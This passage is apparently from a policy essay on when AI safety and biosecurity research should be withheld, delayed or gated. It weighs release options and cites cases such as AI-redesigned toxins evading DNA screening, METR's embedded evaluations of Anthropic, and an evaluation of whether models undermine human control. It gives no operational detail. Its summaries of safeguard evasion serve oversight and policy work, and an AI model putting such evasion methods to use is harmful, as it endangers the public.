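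*International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The risks are still poorly measured, however. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, decided not to recommend restrictions on open weights for the time being and advised the government to monitor the risks instead. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed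 ones.

OpenAI made such a comparison before it released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so on this test the release added little to what open models could already do. But the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the field approaches a dangerous level of capability.

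The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. If each of 50 releases raises the risk by 2% over what it was before, the total risk is

1.02^50 = 2.7

times what it was at the start. Researchers can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in a particular year.

### Estimates of *d* are guesses

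Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider only security benefits. The rule above does weigh benefits against risks, but using it requires numerical estimates of all four quantities, and *d* is usually the hardest to estimate.

How an author summarises her guess can change the decision. Suppose she can say only that *d* is somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000, and she thinks each factor of ten in between is equally likely. Her median estimate is one in a million. At that value, release passes under both values of *g*, even with *H* = 10,000 *B*. But the average harm depends on the mean of *d*, which is

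(0.0001 − 0.00000001)/ln(10,000) = 0.0000109,

or about eleven times the median. Release now fails with *g* at 4.3% and passes with *g* at 14.3%. The highest values of *d* are unlikely, but they account for most of the expected harm, so an author who asks only what will *probably* happen will release too much.

Inexperienced researchers may err in the other direction. The forum post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* argued for caution, but its author later added a note withdrawing some of that support. The author wrote that they had been too new to the field to judge which research was hazardous, and that their determination never to advance AI capabilities, even indirectly, had held back their own progress. An experienced colleague's estimate of *d* would help in either case.

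People who disagree about a release may also be disagreeing about different quantities. Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace the disagreement to beliefs about how much harm misuse or lost openness would do, whether withholding research works, and whether more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who thinks withholding never works believes *d* is close to zero, so no argument about the size of *H* will change her mind. The rule does not include the belief about future systems. A field might still reasonably set up and practise restricted access before it has anything very dangerous to restrict, since officials had no such system ready when they needed one for the bird flu papers.

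### A release cannot be undone

If a file turns out to be dangerous, the website that hosts it can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier for many casual users when the file is a model, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Authors who withhold a detail, however, can usually publish it later.

Waiting is therefore worth something if the authors will learn more in the meantime. Suppose that *H* = 10,000 *B* and *g* = 14.3%, and that there is a 90% chance that the detail is harmless (*d* = 0) and a 10% chance that *d* = 0.0001. The mean of *d* is 0.00001, so releasing the detail today is worth

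0.143 *B* − 0.00001 × 10,000 *B* = 0.043 *B*.

The rule favours release. But suppose that a year of testing would settle whether the detail is harmless, and that the delay would cost a fifth of the gain. The authors would then release the detail only if it was harmless, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.143 *B* = 0.103 *B*,

which is more than twice as much.

This argument justifies a delay only if somebody is going to do the tests. Delay can also do permanent damage. If attackers already know about a flaw and use it while its finder waits, publishing later will not help the people they have harmed.

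### When several groups have the same result

The rule accounts only for the authors' decision, but often several groups have the same result, and any one of them can release it whatever the others decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful releases too common even if everyone involved wants what is best for society.

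In their model, each group estimates the value of the release, and its estimate is the true value plus a random error. A group acts if its own estimate is positive. If the release is really harmful, it happens whenever the most optimistic group is optimistic enough. Suppose that ten groups hold such a detail and each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly judging that it should come out. The probability that at least one publishes it is

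1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%.

If enough groups separately decide whether to publish a dangerous detail, it will probably become public even if each group judges correctly nine times out of ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is worse when nobody can reverse the action, as with publication.

The calculation assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Groups that have read the same papers and talked to the same people tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the probability would be only 10%. But researchers in similar positions do make different choices. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that 27 released their code or prompts and 27 withheld them.

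Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act on their own judgement less readily than they would if they were alone. They could share their reasoning first, but that is awkward when the information itself is hazardous. They could also allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic group. In one version of the model, each of four groups should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Another option is to vote. With ten independent groups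 that each err with probability 0.1, the chance that six or more err together is about one in 7,000. A group that can't contact the others can still consider how such a vote would go.

In 1974, American microbiologists set a precedent by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

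Giving every cautious person a veto doesn't remove the curse, because it also applies when one person can block something useful. If ten people at a company must all approve each paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, the company will block about 65% of its harmless papers.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars were once too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone did some good, whereas modern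 science already rewards independence.

Ellsberg's case is a good reason not to let only insiders vote, particularly when a disclosure would embarrass them. It is a weaker reason to release code that defeats a safeguard. The public needed to read the Pentagon Papers to judge the war, but it can learn that a safeguard fails without seeing the code.

### The case against withholding

One argument for releasing details is that secrets in AI do not last. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding its largest GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that this was futile. AI agents have since made such work much easier. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. If attackers would rediscover a detail in two weeks instead of six months, withholding it would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. In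 the worked example, *d* would fall to about 0.0000004, and release would pass under both citation estimates.

But the students rebuilt a model that OpenAI had already described, which is easier than having the idea. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that very few people outside the research community may be capable of reaching a paper's original insights themselves. They also advise authors to consider the whole population of possible attackers. A government laboratory might need two weeks for something a lone criminal would never manage. We can infer little about how soon a criminal group would make a discovery from the fact that two of the world's best-funded AI companies both made it.

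Shevlane and Dafoe give no measured rates of rediscovery, so both sides are assuming how quickly it happens. Attackers are more likely to catch up quickly if the missing detail is code that an agent could write than if it is data that experts spent months producing.

Critics also argue that secrecy leaves defenders uninformed. Attackers can share a technique among themselves while a small developer, or a hospital running a downloaded model, keeps trusting a safeguard that no longer works. Nobody can warn all of these people privately, because nobody has a list of them. A student who would have invented the fix may never hear about the problem. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* defends publishing its measurements partly on these grounds.

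This is a strong argument for publishing findings, but whether it supports publishing a particular detail depends on what a defender could do with that detail. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. In another of their examples, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, so most owners could do little with the details. By contrast, a developer who has to repair a safeguard may need to see exactly which inputs got past it. Releasing those inputs could lower the overall risk, especially if developers receive them first.

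The third objection is that "risk" can be a pretext. A company could call a result hazardous because it makes a product look bad, or because the method would help a competitor. Outsiders can't easily dispute the claim, since they haven't seen the information. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks unless those who disclose it have some legal protection.

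Withholding code and prompts is not good evidence that authors were worried about misuse. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, only 12 of the 27 papers (44%) that withheld them acknowledged that the work could be dual-use, compared with 70% of the papers that released them. Some authors may have withheld their code because they hadn't got round to tidying it up.

There seem to be no figures on how often companies use safety as an excuse for withholding evidence, so nobody can show that this is rare. One response is to penalize withholding. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that authors who cannot share their evidence even in confidence should be allowed to mention the result, but not to use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. A confidential panel would check whether restricted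 material was really sensitive. Navaie also proposes a formal procedure for ruling on information hazards.

These measures would discourage a company from making reassuring claims based on secret evidence. They would do much less to stop a company from hiding a bad result by submitting no paper. Preventing that requires access for outsiders or protection for employees who speak up. The decision rule does at least make clear that a company's embarrassment or lost sales are not safety reasons to withhold a result, because *H* includes only the harm from misuse.

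### When risk should override openness

Authors should withhold a detail if all of the following are true:

1. Successful misuse could do harm far beyond the value of the paper, such as killing many people or disabling services that millions depend on.
2. Many of the people who might misuse the detail do not have it and would not get it soon without the release.
3. Defenders could not put a fix in place before attackers used the detail.
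4. The paper does most of its good without the detail.

The first condition makes *H* large, the next two keep *d* from being negligible, and the last keeps *g* small. If the possible harm is modest, authors should normally publish, because *d* would have to be thousands of times higher than for a catastrophe to justify the same loss of openness. If attackers already have the detail, withholding it protects almost nobody. If a fix is on the way, a delay is enough. The hardest cases are papers whose value lies mostly in a detail that could also contribute to a catastrophe. Their authors need a way to share that detail with people who would use it well, without releasing it to everyone.

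Authors will often be unsure whether a condition holds. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they should withhold the detail while someone outside the project estimates *d*, because a mistaken release can't be undone and high values of *d*, though unlikely, account for most of the expected harm. If the worst outcome is limited, doubt should count in favour of publishing, because withholding the detail will almost certainly hurt other researchers and vague claims of risk are easy to abuse. Under these conditions, researchers would keep a collection of expert-written answers about building biological weapons private, but would publish the failure rate of a safeguard and the code for most studies of how small research models work.

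## How can a safety result be published without its hazardous part?

Authors can usually publish a finding and restrict only the part an attacker would need. Biomedical researchers use restricted data, but often wait months for it, and some never get it. A restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger share of misuse than of legitimate use.

### Six ways to release a result

| Option | What outsiders can check | Uptake lost | How it fails |
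|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | None | Nobody can recall a dangerous file |
| Findings without operational detail | The reasoning, but not the data or code | People who needed the missing part | Skilled readers, or AI agents, rebuild it |
| Delayed release | Everything, but later | Work that others would have done in the meantime | The secret leaks, or the delay never ends |
| Gated access | Everything, if they get approval | People who are refused or never apply | An approved user leaks the material, or the gatekeeper chooses badly |
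| Private sharing with developers or governments | Only what the recipients publish | Nearly everyone else | The recipients ignore the problem or hide it |
| No release | Nothing | All outside use | Mistakes go unnoticed, and someone else may release the result anyway |

Authors can mix these options within one project, for example by posting the paper, sending the code to a few developers and asking people to apply for the data. They can also start with a restrictive option and loosen it later.

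### Removing the hazard before release

Leaving out operational detail works well when readers can believe the finding without it. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) describes a team that tested whether an AI tool for designing medicines could design nerve agents instead. In less than six hours, the tool produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, including the known weapon VX. The researchers published a warning but withheld the chemical structures. The presence of VX in the results was good evidence that the danger was real. But readers could not check whether the unfamiliar molecules were as toxic as predicted, and the researchers did not make any of them to find out.

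Test sets are harder to publish this way because other researchers need the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", offers a partial solution. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as background someone would have to learn first. Experts removed material they considered too sensitive. Anyone can download the questions and test a model. The AI company xAI, for example, has published scores for its Grok models.

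The drawback is that the benchmark measures dangerous capability only indirectly. A model that does badly on the background questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but one that does well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Because the questions have been public since 2024, developers also have to make sure their models did not memorise the answers during training.

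Li and colleagues also tested a method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. The method requires a collection of texts on the subject, and for biology they used scientific papers already published in journals. They still ask people to apply for access to the collection, presumably because choosing the relevant papers is itself useful work.

### Releasing in stages or after a delay

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early experiment with delaying publication. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and let a few outside groups study the larger models.

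This schedule let researchers at Cornell University measure what each step added. They asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last step, which doubled the model's size, added only 0.19 points. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University students had built their own version more than two months before November, so the final stage of the delay probably protected very little.

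We can't tell whether the earlier stages prevented any harm, because there would also have been little misuse if the model had been harmless from the start.

A delay needs a rule for when it ends. In coordinated disclosure, the delay usually ends with a patch or a deadline, but many AI results have no patch. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose "responsive release" for these cases. Researchers who make a hazardous finding write it up, record the date, and store the paper in an encrypted repository with a statement of why they are holding it back. They publish it once another team publishes something similar or, if they choose, after a set time.

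The proposal lets scientists prove they had a result first without revealing it. Robert Hooke did this in the 1670s by publishing jumbled letters, which he later unscrambled into a Latin sentence about springs. A modern researcher can publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the paper from its hash, but once the paper is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm the text has not changed. The hash does not show that the result is correct.

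Waiting for another team to publish makes sense under the decision rule, since a second paper adds little risk once attackers can read the first. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the two papers would probably split the citations, and that someone has to judge whether the results are similar enough. They also suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption, since waiting might delay useful safety findings. Another problem is that if many laboratories adopt the policy, the least cautious one decides when all the others publish.

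### The protein-design study

A 2025 paper in *Science* combined several of these options. Researchers from Microsoft and partner organisations studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often failed to detect them, even though the new versions might still work. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants on a computer, according to Michigan Public.

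The work went through four stages:

1. *An internal report.* Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote up the weakness in October 2023, in a technical report that Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, lists as the study's starting point.
2. *Private sharing.* Over ten months, the team worked confidentially with DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and others to test the software and write patches.
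3. *A preprint.* *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* described the process, results and recommendations. Microsoft Research dates it to December 2024.
4. *The journal article.* *Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025, with gated access to the sensitive data and code.

The finding was public ten months before the journal article, so the authors could have gained any early-view effect without releasing the sequences. Anyone can download the paper's supplementary document. ChEnected's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the restricted material includes the AI-generated sequences for potential toxins.

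The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the unpublished data and code, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how to request access. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The data and code fall into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to their request, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.

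Under the authors' plan, IBBIS can declassify material if the risk declines, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. This makes IBBIS less dependent on Microsoft than an annual grant would, because the company cannot threaten to stop paying.

Manufacturers had installed the patches by the time the article appeared, but the data remained hazardous. ChEnected reports that each version of the software still missed a few percent of the dangerous sequences. Publishing every sequence would have made those gaps easier to find.

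Approved scientists can repeat the computer analysis. But if one of them finds an error, the agreement may stop her from publishing the sequences that prove it, and other readers would have to trust her or apply for access themselves. Even full access would not show whether the proteins work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the team had not made any of them to find out, and that such experiments might violate the treaties against biological weapons.

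Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts that Microsoft consulted opposed restricting the data, because they wanted others to be able to reproduce and extend the work. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) had warned that biosecurity should not become an "excuse" for keeping new methods secret. They wanted DNA manufacturers to screen orders and keep a record of everything they make, which would control the step where a design becomes a physical substance. The *Science* paper partly supports that approach, because it led to better screening, but it also shows why screening alone may not be enough.

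James Diggans, who co-wrote the paper and heads biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, thinks the number of people trying to misuse made-to-order DNA may be close to zero. His company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. That low number is reassuring, but it includes only orders that somebody found suspicious, and the study showed that the screening software could miss dangerous ones.

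Gated access suited this case unusually well because a small industry could install the patches, the finding was convincing without the sequences, and someone was willing to pay for a gatekeeper. The bird flu researchers had no gatekeeper in 2012. An AI safety researcher with a hazardous dataset would need an organisation like IBBIS that could judge applications for access to AI data.

### What gated access costs

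Clinical trial data offer the best evidence of what happens when researchers have to apply for access. Access is usually restricted to protect patients' privacy rather than for security, but the forms, committees and delays are similar.

*Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* reports on requests to drug companies for individual patients' data from 91 cancer trials. The researchers received data from 70 (77%). The median wait was 123 days, and the shortest was 117. Of the 21 refusals, seven were because companies objected to the statistical plan and four were because they considered the analysis repetitive. Company staff made all 11 of those decisions, although an independent panel was supposed to assess the proposal.

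A four-month wait for data matters more in AI than in cancer research. Turner, Soligo and colleagues published their follow-up to *Emergent Misalignment* within four months of the original. If they had needed to apply for the data and waited as long as the cancer researchers typically did, the data would not have arrived by then.

Other platforms also turn away or delay many users. Yale University's YODA Project handles requests for Johnson & Johnson's trial data. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports that people had asked about more than 200 trials by August 2018, and that the company could share 124 of them. Vivli, a large international platform, takes a few months on average to provide data, according to *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, which reports a trial whose data Vivli distributes. Researchers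 can use Vivli's secure online workspace free for a year, then pay a daily fee.

Many restricted datasets get little use. By July 2019, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had 194 datasets in its repository, BioLINCC. *The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute data* found 1,086 articles that used 79 of them, and none that used the other 115. Access does not always lead to a paper either. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, BioLINCC received 370 requests from 2000 to 2016, and only 30% were associated with a publication.

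Restricted data can still be widely used if enough people want it. *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer's disease* describes NIAGADS, a repository of genetic data that researchers must apply to use. The paper identifies 422 articles that used data from the projects NIAGADS supports. Groups outside the consortia that produced the data wrote about half of those articles.

How an institution organises access also seems to matter. *Clinical trial data sharing* compared 77 trials funded by the heart institute, which runs a central repository, with 77 similar trials funded by the National Cancer Institute, whose system was then decentralised. Outside teams published 53 papers from the heart institute's trials and two from the cancer institute's. Part of the difference is that 20 of the heart trials shared data, compared with four of the cancer trials. The heart trials that shared data also led to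 more outside papers each, 2.65 compared with 0.5, though the cancer figure is very uncertain because it averages only four trials.

A central system costs money to build. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the National Cancer Institute later spent about $130,000 and a year adapting one of its systems to hold data from other studies. Adding the next study took about $17,000 and three months. Those sums are small for a government agency or an AI company, but not for a graduate student with one hazardous dataset.

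None of these studies compares the same data with and without a restriction, so they can't show how much use the restriction prevented. Some datasets would go unused even if anyone could download them.

### When is a gate worth having?

The decision rule can show how much these losses matter. Suppose that only half of the people who would have used an open dataset apply for a gated one, and that 77% of them succeed, as in the cancer study. Gated access then keeps 0.5 × 0.77 = 38.5% of the benefit. Suppose also that it prevents 90% of the added risk. As before, let *g* = 14.3% and *H* = 10,000 *B*, and let *d* be the rise in the probability of harm from a fully open release. Gated access is better than open release if

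*d* > (0.615 × 0.143)/(0.9 × 10,000) = 0.0000098,

and better than no release if

*d* < (0.385 × 0.143)/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.000055.

If *d* is below the first figure, the restriction does more harm to legitimate users than it prevents, so the authors should release the data to everyone. If *d* is above the second, even a tenth of the risk is too much, so they should not release the data at all.

Now suppose the gate prevents only half the risk. The two figures become 0.000018 and 0.000011, and the gate cannot be the best option because no value of *d* is both above the first and below the second. A gate can be the best option only if it lets through a smaller share of the risk than of the benefit. An application form fails this test if honest people find it tedious and dishonest people can easily fake it.

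Gatekeepers can do better by approving applications faster or by giving approved users less to leak. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* explains that Vivli lets users download some data but provides other data only in a secure research environment. Similarly, an AI company can let approved scientists use a model on its own servers without giving them the weights, and can cut off anyone who misuses it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, mentions such programmes for trusted users of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science. NTI has also published a general plan for biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises its main principle as matching the level of access to each tool's risk.

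### Sharing with evaluators who can publish

When a company shares a result only with other developers or a government, the public has to trust the recipients. An outside evaluator can reduce the need for that trust by studying the private evidence and publishing a conclusion, but only if the company can't block a conclusion it dislikes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and access to many internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models'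 architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a few weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had broader redaction rights over this report and could remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

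METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can learn METR's interpretation, but they can't see the evidence they would need to form their own.

Even so, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that an evaluator with access to private data had doubts.

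OpenAI announced a similar programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay lets a company fix a weakness, but an evaluator that depends on the company for continued access may find it hard to refuse a longer delay.

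Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so outside scientists need to see evidence to invent better ones. This is a good argument for publishing test results and the reasoning behind them, but it is weaker for evidence about weapons, which only a few specialists need to see.

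### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

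The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still disclose something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share. Before an evaluator arrives, companies could put in writing what employees may share, which would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share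 information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

### Who should decide?

Neither an author who wants her paper published nor a manager who wants to protect a product is a neutral judge of the paper's risks. The six recommendations in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) divide the responsibility among three groups. Researchers should report more about the possible consequences of their work and discuss them routinely. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and praise people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should make such discussion part of peer review and set up a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

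The recommendations would help most with risks that researchers had simply not considered. They give nobody the power to stop a release.

Wasil and colleagues propose that each leading AI company set up a "catastrophic risk review board", with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. Board members would read the abstract of each paper, let most papers through, and examine the rest within a fixed time, such as two weeks. They could recommend publishing a paper, withholding it, or removing certain details. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire on how the paper might be misused, whether it might intensify competition between AI companies, and what alternatives to full disclosure exist.

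Wasil and colleagues expected a board to fully review only three to ten decisions, based on how many papers companies were publishing at the time (OpenAI's website listed 18 for 2022). AI agents have since made research much faster, so a board might now have far more to read. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a questionnaire can become a formality, and that researchers may use it to justify a decision they have already made.

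The larger weakness is that the board's members work for the company. Wasil and colleagues recognise that members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper their managers were eager to publish. They let each company decide whether its board's decisions are binding, and suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run the boards. They also want the board to consider the company's interests alongside catastrophic risks. That is realistic, but when a board rejects a paper, outsiders can't tell whether it was because of the risks or the company's interests.

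### Commercial secrecy

Companies do restrict research for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" generative AI papers and made its approval process stricter (*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*). A former employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might have looked like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses.

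Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are harder to classify. Publishing information that helps other companies build more capable models could speed up a dangerous race, but withholding it would also protect Anthropic's lead. Either motive could explain the redactions, so the redactions alone are no evidence of which mattered more.

A company could make its decisions to withhold material easier to judge by giving a reason for each thing it withholds, such as misuse, competition between developers, or its own commercial interests. An evaluator who has seen the material could then say whether the reason is plausible. METR already has the right to comment on Anthropic's redactions, but people outside a company can't comment on a paper if they don't know it exists. A review board should therefore at least publish how many papers it rejects and why, even if it keeps their titles secret.
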